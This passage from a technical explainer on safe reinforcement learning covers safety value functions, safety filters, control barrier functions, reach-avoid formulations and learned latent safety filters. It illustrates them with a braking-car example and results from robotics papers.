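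The disadvantage is that f must be known. Q-learning needs only observations of what happens next, so it suits a simulator with no usable equations or a real robot. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* also notes that methods like DeepReach enforce the differential equation locally and don't by themselves describe the solution as the single fixed point of a Bellman equation. A small average discrepancy can hide a larger error near the boundary, so the network still needs checking.

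### Failures during training

An agent that learns the boundary from experience needs data from both sides of it, so it has to visit states from which it may not recover. If a robot vacuum cleaner never goes within two metres of the stairs, it has no evidence about how late it can brake. Its network will still produce a value for a robot rolling towards the edge, but that value will be a guess based on other states.

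In simulation, a failure takes only computing time, and researchers can cause failures on purpose, as Chen and colleagues did with their pushes. On a real robot, each failure may break something. The simulated hands that Mani and colleagues trained dropped their pens thousands of times, even with an estimate of how near danger was.

Eisele and colleagues reduce such failures by letting the agent practise inside a learned model. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, takes its name from Dyna, an older family of methods in which an agent learns partly from simulated experience. It starts with some data from the real environment and a definition of failure, and then repeats these steps:

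1. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state. Where their predictions disagree, the model is uncertain.
2. Using only simulated trajectories, it trains a safety filter, which changes the task policy's action when that action looks too dangerous. The filter has to avoid both failures and states where the model is uncertain.
3. It tests the filter in the model and continues training until the filter passes.
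4. It trains the task policy with the filter in place, using both simulated and real experience.
5. It adds the new real data to the old and retrains the model.

At first the model is reliable only near the states in the initial data, so the filter keeps the agent close to them. As data accumulates, the reliable region grows and the filter lets the agent move farther out. The agent can therefore approach the boundary gradually, and most of its mistakes happen in the model, where they do no harm.

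Eisele and colleagues tested this on two simulated systems, a cart that must balance a pole while moving to a goal and a two-legged walking robot. Compared with established methods for safe reinforcement learning, Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 and performed the tasks as well or better.

This is strong evidence that an agent doesn't need to fail often in the real environment to learn how to avoid failure. However, the filter maximises the sum of rewards described earlier instead of learning the safety value. That sum reflects how long the agent will last, not how close it will come to failure. Eisele and colleagues consider it infeasible to learn an accurate value for every state and action in systems this complex, and they concentrate the training data where it is most informative.

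The protection also depends on detecting where the model is unreliable. If all the networks make the same wrong prediction, the filter treats the state as familiar because they agree. For example, networks trained only on dry floors may all predict that a robot can stop in time on a wet one.

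## Keeping an agent with a task inside the safe set

The safety value does not account for the task, so an agent with a task needs more than that value. Designers can learn the safety value separately and use it to correct a task policy, or train a single policy to perform the task and stay safe.

### A safety filter, step by step

A safety filter sits between the task policy and the agent's motors. At every step:

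1. The task policy proposes an action, u.
2. The filter looks up Q(x, u), the safety value of that action.
3. If this value is at least zero, the agent carries out the proposal.
4. If it is below zero, a fallback policy chooses the action instead, usually the one with the highest safety value.

Suppose the braking car is heading for the wall at 20 m/s and its task policy always proposes holding that speed. To stop in time, the car must start braking fully at least 40 metres from the wall. The filter makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels two metres. At 43 metres, holding speed would take the car to 41 metres, where V is 1, so the filter accepts. At 41 metres, holding speed would take it to 39 metres, where V is −1, so the filter rejects the proposal and brakes fully, stopping the car one metre from the wall. The filter has to step in whenever the car is less than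 42 metres away, because another step at 20 m/s would take it past the 40-metre line.

If the values are exact and the agent starts in the safe set, this works for any task policy, even one that picks actions at random. Every safe state has at least one action that leads to another safe state, so the fallback policy always has a safe action to choose.

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) describes a variant called a last-resort filter, which checks the value of the present state instead of the proposed action. At 41 metres V is still 1, so this filter would let the car continue to 39 metres and then brake too late, and the car would hit the wall at about 3 m/s. A designer can prevent this by setting the filter to step in at a threshold above zero. The threshold also gives some protection against errors in a learned value. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*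 tests a range of thresholds for its learned filter and selects 0.4 for one task and 0.1 for another.

### Control barrier functions

The filter so far does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. Oh and colleagues point out that this can surprise a human driver and weaken their sense of control. A control barrier function allows smoother corrections. It is a function h(x) that is negative in every failed state, and for which some available action always satisfies

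h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x)

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. In other words, h may lose at most a fraction α of its value in one step. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that meets this condition. If h starts at zero or higher, it can never become negative.

The safety value can serve as h. For the car, V shrinks in each step by the distance covered times the share of full braking that the car does not use. With α = 0.05, a car at 20 m/s whose task policy proposes no braking gets these corrections:

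| Distance to the wall | V | Braking with the first filter | Braking with the barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | none | none |
| 60 m | 20 | none | 50% |
| 50 m | 10 | none | 75% |
| 41 m | 1 | 100% | 97% |

The barrier function starts braking almost 40 metres earlier, and its correction grows gradually. With α = 1, it would permit the same actions as the first filter, but at 41 metres it would brake at only about half strength, because that is enough to keep V from falling below zero in the next step.

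Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The margin itself usually doesn't work. If h is the distance to the wall and α is 0.1, a car 30 metres away at 20 m/s may move three metres closer in one step. The car covers only two metres, so the filter accepts the proposal to hold speed, although a crash is already unavoidable. Below about 20 metres, even full braking can't satisfy the condition. Engineers often settle for an h that works on only part of the safe set, which makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be.

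Oh and colleagues learned the safety value from experience in a realistic car-racing simulator and used it as the barrier function, so their filter needed no equations of motion. They tested it with 83 people. The filter improved safety and satisfaction over unassisted driving without making drivers feel less in control. It also improved comfort, satisfaction and the sense of control over a last-resort filter, and was at least as robust.

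### Filters that need only a way to safety

A designer who can't compute the safe set may still know one safe place and one way to get there. For a car on an empty road, the safe place could be any position at standstill, which the car reaches by braking. A backup-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by this backup manoeuvre. It accepts the action if the simulated trajectory never fails and ends in the safe place.

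Such a filter can only be as permissive as its backup. With full braking as the backup, the filter steps in at 42 metres, as the exact filter does. With half-strength braking, which takes 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, it steps in at 82 metres.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three methods of this kind:

- Model predictive shielding simulates the task policy for one step and then switches to the backup.
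- Gatekeeper tries many switching times and looks for the latest one that works.
- A backup control barrier function uses the simulated backup to define a safe set, then picks the action closest to the proposal that keeps the agent inside it.

They argue that the first and third methods step in too often because both check whether the backup would work if it started almost immediately, even when the task policy could safely continue and use the backup later. In one of their simulations, a robot has to travel along a corridor that is repeatedly swept by a faster obstacle as wide as the corridor. The only refuge on the way is a pocket in the side wall. In a second simulation, a car drives along a clear lane, and its backup is to change to an empty lane on the far side of another vehicle.

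| Method | Corridor: task policy left alone | Corridor: reached the goal | Motorway: task policy left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% of the time | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two methods, the robot kept retreating to the pocket. With gatekeeper, it hid there once, let the obstacle pass and went on to the goal. The results are averages over only five trials, but a theorem also supports the advantage over model predictive shielding. It shows that gatekeeper accepts every proposal that shielding accepts, provided gatekeeper's search includes a switch after one step. However, in the corridor gatekeeper simulated the task policy up to ten seconds ahead, so it relied on a forecast of the obstacle's movements over that time.

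The backup manoeuvre can also be learned. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small region in which a simple controller provably keeps the system safe. They then train a backup policy to reach this region quickly without failing. The filter simulates the learned policy from the current state and relies on it only if the simulation succeeds, so nobody has to prove beforehand that the policy works.

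They tested this on a simulated drone with ten state variables. The drone had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross. The learned backup could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for one designed by hand. This larger set of recoverable states let the drone follow the loop more closely, reducing its typical position error from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. It stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes. The guarantee holds only if the equations of motion are known.

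### Does filtering cost performance?

Many researchers assume that a filter makes an agent worse at its task. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that it doesn't have to. The theorem concerns what the paper calls a perfect filter, which has two properties:

- Whatever the task policy proposes, the filter's output is a safe action, meaning that every state it could lead to is in the safe set.
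- If the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The theorem also assumes that the agent starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter don't change over time. Under these conditions:

1. The agent never fails, even during training.
2. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place.
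3. The best policy for the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. A perfect filter can output every safe action and no others, so choosing the best proposal amounts to choosing the best safe action. The filtered problem therefore has the same Bellman equation, and the same solution, as the problem in which the agent may choose only safe actions.

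The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe agent, so an agent that is allowed to fail might still earn more. It describes where learning ends up, not how long it takes. A barrier function with α below 1 does not meet the theorem's conditions, because it changes some proposals that are already safe.

The paper's experiments used a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a walled square. The researchers learned a safety value and a fallback policy, then built two filters from them. One filter relied on the learned value, and the other simulated the fallback policy for up to 100 steps to check that the robot could stop. With the simulating filter, the robot had no violations while learning either task, in five training runs each. With the learned-value filter, it had some violations, but fewer than with CPO or an ordinary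 algorithm whose episodes ended at a violation. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as these alternatives. On the circling task, the agent with the simulating filter learned faster and earned more reward, possibly because it spent less time driving into walls.

Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The first sometimes allowed failures, and the second may have rejected some safe actions because its fallback policy was only the best that training had found. The results therefore suggest that the theorem's conclusion holds approximately for good filters, at least on simple tasks.

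Task policies trained without a filter have done less well when one is added. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has learned to drive straight towards dust, and there is dust just beyond the top step. The robot rolls towards the stairs, the fallback policy backs it away, and then the task policy takes over and drives it forward again. The robot could repeat this forever, staying safe but cleaning nothing. Engineers call this oscillation chattering. If the robot had trained with the filter, it would have learned that driving at the stairs brings no reward, and it would have gone to clean somewhere else.

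When Yun and colleagues trained a task policy for their drone without the filter and added it only afterwards, the drone was still safe in every episode, but its tracking errors were 41–45% larger than when the policy had trained with the filter. When they trained a policy with the filter and removed it for the test, the drone broke the height limit in every episode. An agent that trains with a filter has no reason to learn to avoid unsafe proposals, since they never lead to failure, so it has to keep the filter permanently.

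Filtering doesn't have to reduce performance if the filter is permissive enough and the agent trains with it. Learning can still be harder, because the filter may turn many different proposed actions into the same action, and the agent then can't tell from the results which proposal was better.

### Reaching a goal without failing first

Some tasks consist of getting somewhere safely. For these, a designer can put the task into the value itself. Let ℓ(x) be a target margin, which is at least zero when the agent is in the target set. The reach-avoid value satisfies

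V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) } }

The inner maximum is a choice between counting the present state as the arrival and continuing to a better one. The outer minimum cancels any success that comes after a failure. The value is at least zero exactly when some policy reaches the target without failing first. (This is in the convention used here. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use the opposite signs.)

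Like the safety Bellman equation, this one needs discounting before an algorithm can learn from any starting guess:

V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ g(x), ℓ(x) } + γ min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) } }

Here discounting errs on the side of caution. If the episode ends now, the agent gets credit only if it is already at the target. Suppose the target margin is −1 along a safe track and 1 at its end, where the agent can stay, and the safety margin is always large. The value n steps before the end is 2γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is negative at 69 or more steps from the end, so the agent wrongly treats a reachable target as out of reach. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues prove that discounting never causes the opposite mistake, and that the error disappears as γ approaches 1. The proof applies to the exact solution, but a neural network can be wrong in either direction, so they treat the learned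 policy as untrusted and check its plans in simulation before the agent follows them.

A reach-avoid value covers safety only until the agent reaches its target. If the target is anywhere within five metres of the wall, the braking car succeeds by passing the five-metre mark at 20 m/s, even though it then crashes. Sharpless and colleagues saw this in a small grid world, where agents avoided an obstacle but ended up where a later collision was inevitable. They replace ℓ(x) with the smaller of ℓ(x) and the ordinary safety value, so arriving counts only if the agent can stay safe afterwards. The car must then be going no faster than about 7 m/s at the five-metre mark.

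They prove that this gives the right answer when the dynamics are deterministic. They trained agents on simulated robots and an F-16 fighter jet, and compared them with ten other methods over 1,000 test trajectories per task. Their method came first or second in every task. When they added random noise to the motion of a running robot, the method kept its lead at moderate noise levels, but at the highest level all the methods did equally badly at arriving and staying safe.

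None of these values measures the cost the agent incurs in reaching its target. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a cost to minimise and allows for random dynamics. Its value is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely. Its algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, so a very different policy might be better.

### Maximising reward and safety together

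Many tasks have no single target, and the agent simply has to earn as much reward as it can without failing. Ganai, Gong and colleagues, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), propose a method for this called RESPO. It estimates p(x), the probability that the agent will break a constraint from state x even if it acts as safely as possible. The policy then maximises

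(1 − p) × return − p × discounted sum of violations

and, where it can avoid violations altogether, it must do so. If p is 0, the agent pursues reward under this strict condition. If p is 1, it forgets about reward and tries to do as little damage as possible. In a deterministic environment, with γ close enough to 1, the best policy also returns to safety whenever that is possible.

Outside the safe set, RESPO sums the violations because the worst violation alone can be a poor guide. Suppose a car has already broken a speed limit by 30 km/h. Its smallest margin stays at −30 whether it then slows to the limit or keeps speeding by 20 km/h for the next hour, but the sum of its violations is larger if it keeps speeding. This difference matters only if the agent can carry on after a failure, as it could in these experiments.

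Ganai, Gong and colleagues prove that RESPO converges to a locally optimal policy, assuming finitely many states and actions, smooth functions, and a policy that can meet the safety condition wherever it is achievable. The parts of the algorithm must also learn at different speeds, with the estimates of reward and violations changing fastest, followed by the policy, then p, and finally the weight on the safety condition. When the researchers made p learn much faster or slower, the agents became too cautious and collected less reward.

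The proof doesn't guarantee safety during training, and the trained agents were not always safe either. On a simulated running robot, RESPO had no violations and earned more reward than any other safe method. RESPO still had some violations when a robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, but another method that earned slightly more reward had over three times as many.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues put both objectives into one recursion in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. Leaving out disturbances, the value of an action is

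Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g } + γ min{ r + max over u′ of Q(x′, u′), Y(x, u) }

where r is the reward, which is never negative, and Y is the safety value of the agent's own current policy. The designer first multiplies the margin by a large number, K, which makes Y larger too. If an action is safe and K is large enough, both minimums pick the terms with the reward, and the equation becomes r + γ max Q, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the action leads to failure, Y is far below zero and pulls the value down with it, whatever reward the agent could have collected on the way.

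How large K must be depends on how close safe policies come to failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the return can reach 100, and the paper's formula requires every safe policy's scaled safety value to be at least 101. If the smallest unscaled value is 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. If that value is zero, no finite K is guaranteed to be enough, although under a further condition the loss of reward shrinks as K grows.

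Y depends on the policy, the policy depends on Q, and Q depends on Y. A tiny change in Q can switch the best action and change Y abruptly. The algorithm therefore updates Y quickly and Q slowly, so that Y always roughly describes the current policy. Rao and colleagues prove that, for a finite number of states and actions, the agent ends up with the highest return any safe policy can achieve, even against the worst disturbances.

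Two of the proof's assumptions are demanding. First, learning must end up near a Q that already separates safe actions from unsafe ones, and the proof doesn't show that learning gets there from an arbitrary start. Second, the safety value of every unsafe action must be clearly negative. Discounting can make that value positive when failure is certain but far away, as on the one-way track, and multiplying by K doesn't change its sign.

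They tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated robots while an adversary tried to make each one fail. The table shows the average return for five of them, with the average cost of violations per episode in brackets. The last column gives results for an established method that limits average cost.

| Robot | Joint method | Safety filter | Limit on average cost (PPO-Lagrangian) |
|---|---|---|---|
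| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) |
| Balancing pole | 999 (0.00) | 1,000 (0.00) | 506 (0.60) |
| Walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) |
| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) |
| Walker with a speed limit | 1,842 (0.01) | 547 (0.35) | 1,583 (1.56) |

The joint method earned more reward than the filter on 10 of the 11 robots, and its average cost was never above 0.03. This gap suggests that an imperfect filter can greatly reduce reward. It doesn't contradict the theorem about perfect filters, because this filter did not prevent every violation. One practical advantage of the filter is that designers can reuse it for a new task, whereas Y describes a policy trained for only one task.

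Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee no longer holds with neural networks. They also acknowledge that a very large K can make training unstable, so they raise K as far as they can by trial and error. Their method also needs a continuous margin and full knowledge of the state, which they say are often hard to specify perfectly in unstructured real-world settings.

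## Who defines the failure set, and how

So far, someone has always supplied the failure set and a margin that measures the distance to it. For a wall or a staircase, both can be written in a line of code. But suppose a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Its margin would have to combine the grip, the shape of the bag and the position of every sweet into one number that falls below zero exactly when the first sweet drops out. Nobody knows how to write such a function, and the robot couldn't evaluate it anyway, because its cameras can't see inside the bag. Yet anyone can tell from a photograph of the table whether sweets have spilled.

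### Learning what failure looks like

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a safety filter from judgements like these. Their latent safety filter has three learned parts:

- **World model.** An encoder compresses each camera image, together with the robot's own joint or gripper readings, into a vector of numbers, the latent state z. Another network predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action.
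- **Failure classifier.** A person labels recorded images as failed or not failed. A small network learns to give failed images a negative score, ℓ(z), and all others a positive one.
- **Safety value.** The discounted safety Bellman equation applies as before, with ℓ(z) in place of the margin and the world model in place of the dynamics.

The classifier's training loss adds max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) for each safe image and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) for each failed one. If δ is 1, a safe image with a score ℓ(z) of 0.2 adds 0.8 to the loss, and one with a score of 1 or more adds nothing. If δ were 0, the network could reach zero loss by scoring every image as zero.

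The agent learns the safety value from imagined futures, in which the world model starts from a recorded image and predicts the results of a series of actions. In one experiment the researchers stopped each prediction after 25 steps, because longer ones drift away from anything in the recordings. The world model can simulate any number of spilled bags, but only if the recordings include some real spills.

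The researchers first measured how much accuracy is lost by working from images, using a problem that a grid can solve exactly. A simulated car moving at constant speed had to steer around a round obstacle. A filter that used the car's true position and a hand-written margin misclassified 1.9% of states and avoided the obstacle from 246 of 250 safe starting states. The latent filter, which used only images, the car's heading and failure labels, misclassified 2.4% of states and avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250.

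In another simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so distance to them would have been the wrong measure of safety. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier's score turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen.

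The table compares the filter with the task policy alone, trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, and with SQRL, an existing method that steps in when the estimated risk of failure exceeds a threshold. The filter and SQRL used the same world model and classifier, and each row covers 50 attempts.

| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
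| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter matched the stricter version of SQRL on safety without making the robot give up the task. With the filter, the robot still knocked over a block in one of every five attempts.

For the bag of sweets, the researchers used a real robot arm and 1,300 recordings, in 150 of which the robot picked up the bag and spilled sweets. They tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four runs with it, and in three of those four only a single sweet fell out. A better policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter also worked on bags of other colours, but not on some stiffer bags of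 another brand, probably because the world model mispredicted how they would move.

### What a score loses compared with a distance

People label images as failed or not failed because this is much easier than judging how close each one is to failure. The resulting classifier also gives little information about closeness. In the extreme case, it scores every safe image 1 and every failed image −1, so all safe states have the same safety value. A filter that switches to a fallback policy can still work, because it uses only the sign of the value. But a control barrier function can no longer correct the agent gradually, because the value stays at 1 until the agent reaches failure, then drops to −1.

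Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found this problem in latent safety filters. They also proved a related bound. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, the discounted safety value changes by at most

L × max{ 1, (1 − γ) / (1 − γL_f) }

L_f measures how far one step of the dynamics can drive neighbouring states apart, and γL_f must be below 1. If the dynamics never drive states apart, the second term is at most 1, and the value is at least as smooth as the margin. A smooth margin is therefore enough for a smooth value. The paper also claims that a smooth margin is necessary, but that doesn't follow from an upper bound, and the support for it comes from the experiments.

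Their remedy needs no extra labels. During training, they blend the latent states of safe and failed images in random proportions, and penalise the classifier if its score doesn't change at a steady rate from one to the other. In a car simulation, this cut the largest jump in the score between two steps from 1.2 to 0.17, with no loss of accuracy.

They then returned to the bag of sweets and ran 60 trials of each method. The task policy alone spilled sweets in 62% of trials and succeeded in the other 38%. Every filter they tested prevented all spills, but the switching filter left the robot stuck so often that it still lifted the bag in only 38% of trials. A barrier function based on the ordinary classifier did no better. With the smoother score, the success rate rose to 80%.

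Even a smooth score has no unit that a person could check. A latent state halfway between a safe image and a failed one may not be half as far from a spill as the safe one. Researchers can also rescale the score to suit the learning algorithm. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), for example, uses tanh(0.1ℓ) as the margin, where ℓ is the score. This keeps the score's sign but changes its size.

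A classifier also depends on what information the encoder keeps. A pan at 30 °C and one at 200 °C can look identical to a camera, and if the encoder gives them the same latent state, no filter can distinguish them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes three ways designers add failure labels. They can train a classifier on a finished world model, as in the experiments with sweets, use the labels while training the world model, as in the block experiment, or train a separate encoder on the labels alone and place it beside the world model.

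### Inferring the constraint from safe behaviour

A designer with no examples of failure may still have recordings of someone avoiding it. Inverse constraint learning infers from these demonstrations what the person was avoiding. If a driver never takes a route that would have saved time, the algorithm infers that something on that route is forbidden.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that this method generally doesn't recover the failure set. Their argument runs as follows:

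1. A safe demonstrator never enters the failure set.
2. Every policy that starts in the unavoidable-failure region ends in failure, so a safe demonstrator never enters that region either.
3. "Stay out of the failure set" and "stay out of the unavoidable-failure region" therefore permit exactly the same policies.
4. Demonstrations can't reveal which of these two rules the demonstrator was following.

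The algorithm settles on the larger region because it compares where the demonstrator goes with where an unconstrained agent goes. With negative values meaning danger, its score for a state is

log( demonstrator's visits / unconstrained agent's visits )

The score is minus infinity wherever the demonstrator never goes. If the demonstrator visits every safe state at least occasionally, the score is minus infinity exactly in the unavoidable-failure region. For example, if a careful driver demonstrates the braking car, the car will never be 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, because it could no longer stop. The algorithm will mark that state as forbidden, even though the car hasn't hit anything.

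The proof assumes perfect optimisation and a demonstrator whose behaviour is varied enough to cover all safe states. Real demonstrations leave gaps, and the algorithm may forbid a harmless state because no demonstration visited it. Qadri and colleagues tested the result with about 200 demonstrations from each of two simulated cars, one more agile than the other, driving around the same round obstacle. The algorithm learned a larger forbidden region for the less agile car, and both regions resembled the unavoidable-failure regions that the team had computed on a grid. The team suggests that the difference between the failure set and the unavoidable-failure set went unnoticed before because earlier studies often used agile systems, for which the two sets nearly coincide.

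The difference matters when a designer moves the learned constraint to another agent. The wall is in the same place for every car, but the unavoidable-failure region depends on the brakes. Suppose the demonstrations come from the usual car, which brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A new car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs only 20 metres, but the learned constraint will still make it start braking 40 metres from the wall.

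Suppose the new car brakes at only 4 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If it treats the learned region as a failure set and computes its own safety value, it will start braking in time. Under Qadri and colleagues' assumptions, this can't make a less agile agent overcautious, although they expect it to. They assume that the agent's unavoidable-failure region contains the demonstrator's, so any policy that keeps the agent safe already avoids both. But if the designer skips the calculation and uses the learned boundary directly, the car may brake too late. At 45 metres from the wall and 20 m/s, it is outside the learned region but will still hit the wall.

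To recover the failure set itself, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from agents with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them avoid. For cars approaching a wall, this shared region shrinks towards the wall as cars with better brakes are added. The method requires at least one very agile demonstrator. If any one of the learned constraints wrongly leaves out a dangerous state, the combined constraint will too.

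Designers who already know the failure set can give the learner a description of the agent instead. *CrossSafe* does this for five two-armed robots, because the same hand movement can make one robot's elbow hit an obstacle while another's stays clear. A single network takes each robot's joints and links as input and learns the safety value for all five. The filter cut the collision rate from 64% to 40% on robots included in its training, and to 50% on average for a robot left out of it. For one of the five robots, the filter trained without it raised the collision rate from 52% to 56%.

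### Changing the constraint while the agent is running

All these methods fix the failure set before the agent starts work. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let a user change it by showing the robot an image of what to avoid. The margin is

g(z) = c − similarity(z, image)

The similarity is 1 if the two latent vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An extra network first transforms the vectors so that similar failures end up close together. The method sets the cut-off, c, so that a chosen share, such as 90%, of the image pairs that a person has judged to show the same failure count as a match. During training, the method picks recorded images at random and treats each one as the failure, so one network learns the safety value for all of them.

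The researchers tested AnySafe on a simulated car with 50 different images. It classed 8% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4% for a latent filter trained on one fixed constraint. Without the extra network, AnySafe classed 48% as safe. On a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table, the chocolates came too close to the forbidden area less than 2% of the time. The researchers also trained three fixed filters, each for a different area. When the forbidden area lay between two of those areas, AnySafe detected the danger but none of the fixed filters did.

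The method still relies on hand-written distances. Someone had to supply the positions of the car and the chocolates, and the extra network learned from those positions what "similar" means. It is not obvious what could be used in place of positions for a spill. The robot can also avoid only things that appeared in the world model's training images.

Describing failures in words would be more convenient than showing them in images. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one filter to follow instructions such as "avoid the milk box". In a simulated task in which a robot arm had to move a block using camera images, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of episodes, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a separate test, the controller steered the arm towards either a named object or an unnamed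 one. The arm hit the named object in 26% of trials and touched the unnamed one in 74%, so the filter was responding to the instruction. With objects absent from its training data, the filter barely distinguished between the two, with figures of 52% and 60%.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether existing AI models could replace the person who labels failures. They gave 11 vision-language models a written description of the constraint, 250 images of failures and 250 images of safe states. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe states but only 56% of the failures. Four models recognised fewer than 2% of the failures. The researchers therefore trained their filter with distances from the simulator.

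### Failures that nobody listed

The overall margin is the smallest of the margins for each failure mode, so leaving out a failure mode has the same effect as giving it an infinite margin. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has margins for falling down stairs, hitting a toddler and running out of battery. If it drives through dog feces and spreads them through the house, all three margins stay positive. Its safety value may be correct for the failure set it was given, so neither more training nor a better algorithm would help.

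Learned classifiers have the same weakness. A network trained to recognise spilled sweets has not learned to flag a failure when the robot crushes them inside the bag.

*Human-AI Safety* describes this as a gap between two failure sets. One contains every state in which a person's critical need goes unmet, and the other contains the states that the AI system recognises as failures. A safety filter can protect only against the second. The paper lists four ways to narrow the gap:

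| | Someone states the need | The system infers the need |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by many people | Rules that designers build in | Common sense, such as keeping metal out of the microwave |
| Specific to one person | Direct feedback, such as telling the system about a severe allergy | Behaviour over time, such as signs that a topic distresses someone |

The paper also separates needs from values. Needs become constraints that must always hold, while values go into the objective, where the system can trade them off against one another. It calls for many different people to have a say in what counts as a need.

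But people's needs can conflict. If everyone's list counts, each new person can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it. If one housemate insists that the robot never enter the bedroom, another has asthma and needs the bedroom kept free of dust, and only the robot can clean it, then no policy satisfies both and the safe set is empty. With a reward, the robot could compromise by cleaning the bedroom once a week, but hard constraints don't allow that. Someone has to decide, without help from the mathematics, which demand is a need and which is a preference.

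### What designers can do, and what it costs

One response to unlisted failures is to treat anything unfamiliar as a failure, as Eisele and colleagues do when their learned models disagree. The agent then avoids harmless novelty too, and the method misses harm in familiar surroundings, such as a vacuum cleaner slowly wearing a hole in a rug it crosses every day. Gaps in the training data can also shrink the safe set a great deal. When Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained a world model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left, the filter classed states as unsafe if avoiding the obstacle required a right turn.

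Designers can also keep the agent further away from the failures they know about. This helps with an unlisted failure only if it lies near a listed one. A robot that stays two metres from the stairs is no less likely to run into the dog's mess in the hall. Extra caution can also keep the agent from doing its task. In the block experiment, SQRL's stricter risk threshold prevented only a few more falls, and the robot usually got nothing done.

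The remaining option is to let people revise the constraint by image, instruction or retraining. Often they will do this only after something has gone wrong, which is acceptable for a stained carpet but not for a serious injury. Instructions can also be ambiguous. Tabbara and colleagues told their robot to grasp a cube of a certain colour when the block of that colour was a cylinder. The robot followed the colours correctly in 64% of trials, but whether it should have refused depends on what the user meant.

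A revision to the failure set can also come too late for the agent to obey. A safety filter's guarantee holds only if the agent starts in the safe set, and the revision can leave the agent outside that set. The braking car has a safety value of 10 when it is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. If its passenger then says it must stay at least 15 metres from the wall, the value drops to −5, and even with full braking the car will stop five metres too close.

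## How a learned boundary goes wrong, and how it is checked

Even if the designer has listed every failure, the agent may learn the boundary in the wrong place. When the braking car is 41 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, the filter should prevent it from holding its speed, because the next state has a safety value of −1. If the network makes a false-safe error and estimates that value at 1, the filter lets the car hold its speed and the car hits the wall. If the network makes a false-unsafe error and gives a value of −1 when the car is still 60 metres away, the filter brakes unnecessarily and the passenger arrives late.

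Papers often call these errors false positives and false negatives, but not consistently. Feng and colleagues call a false-safe error a false positive, while Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, call it a false negative. The rates can also have different denominators. If 10% of states are unsafe and a network classifies a fifth of those as safe, its false-safe rate is 20% as a share of unsafe states but 2% as a share of all states.

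Discounting causes some false-safe errors even in a perfect network, as the one-way track showed. The other causes lie in the network, the world model and the sensors.

### Why a small average error is not enough

A filter that switches to a fallback policy uses only the sign of the value, so an error matters only if it changes that sign. Suppose we test two networks on 1,000 states. The first gives every state a value one metre too low. The second is exact in 990 states, but gives 3 in the other ten, where the true value is −2. The average error is 1 metre for the first network and 0.05 metres for the second, yet only the second makes false-safe errors, one in each of those ten states.

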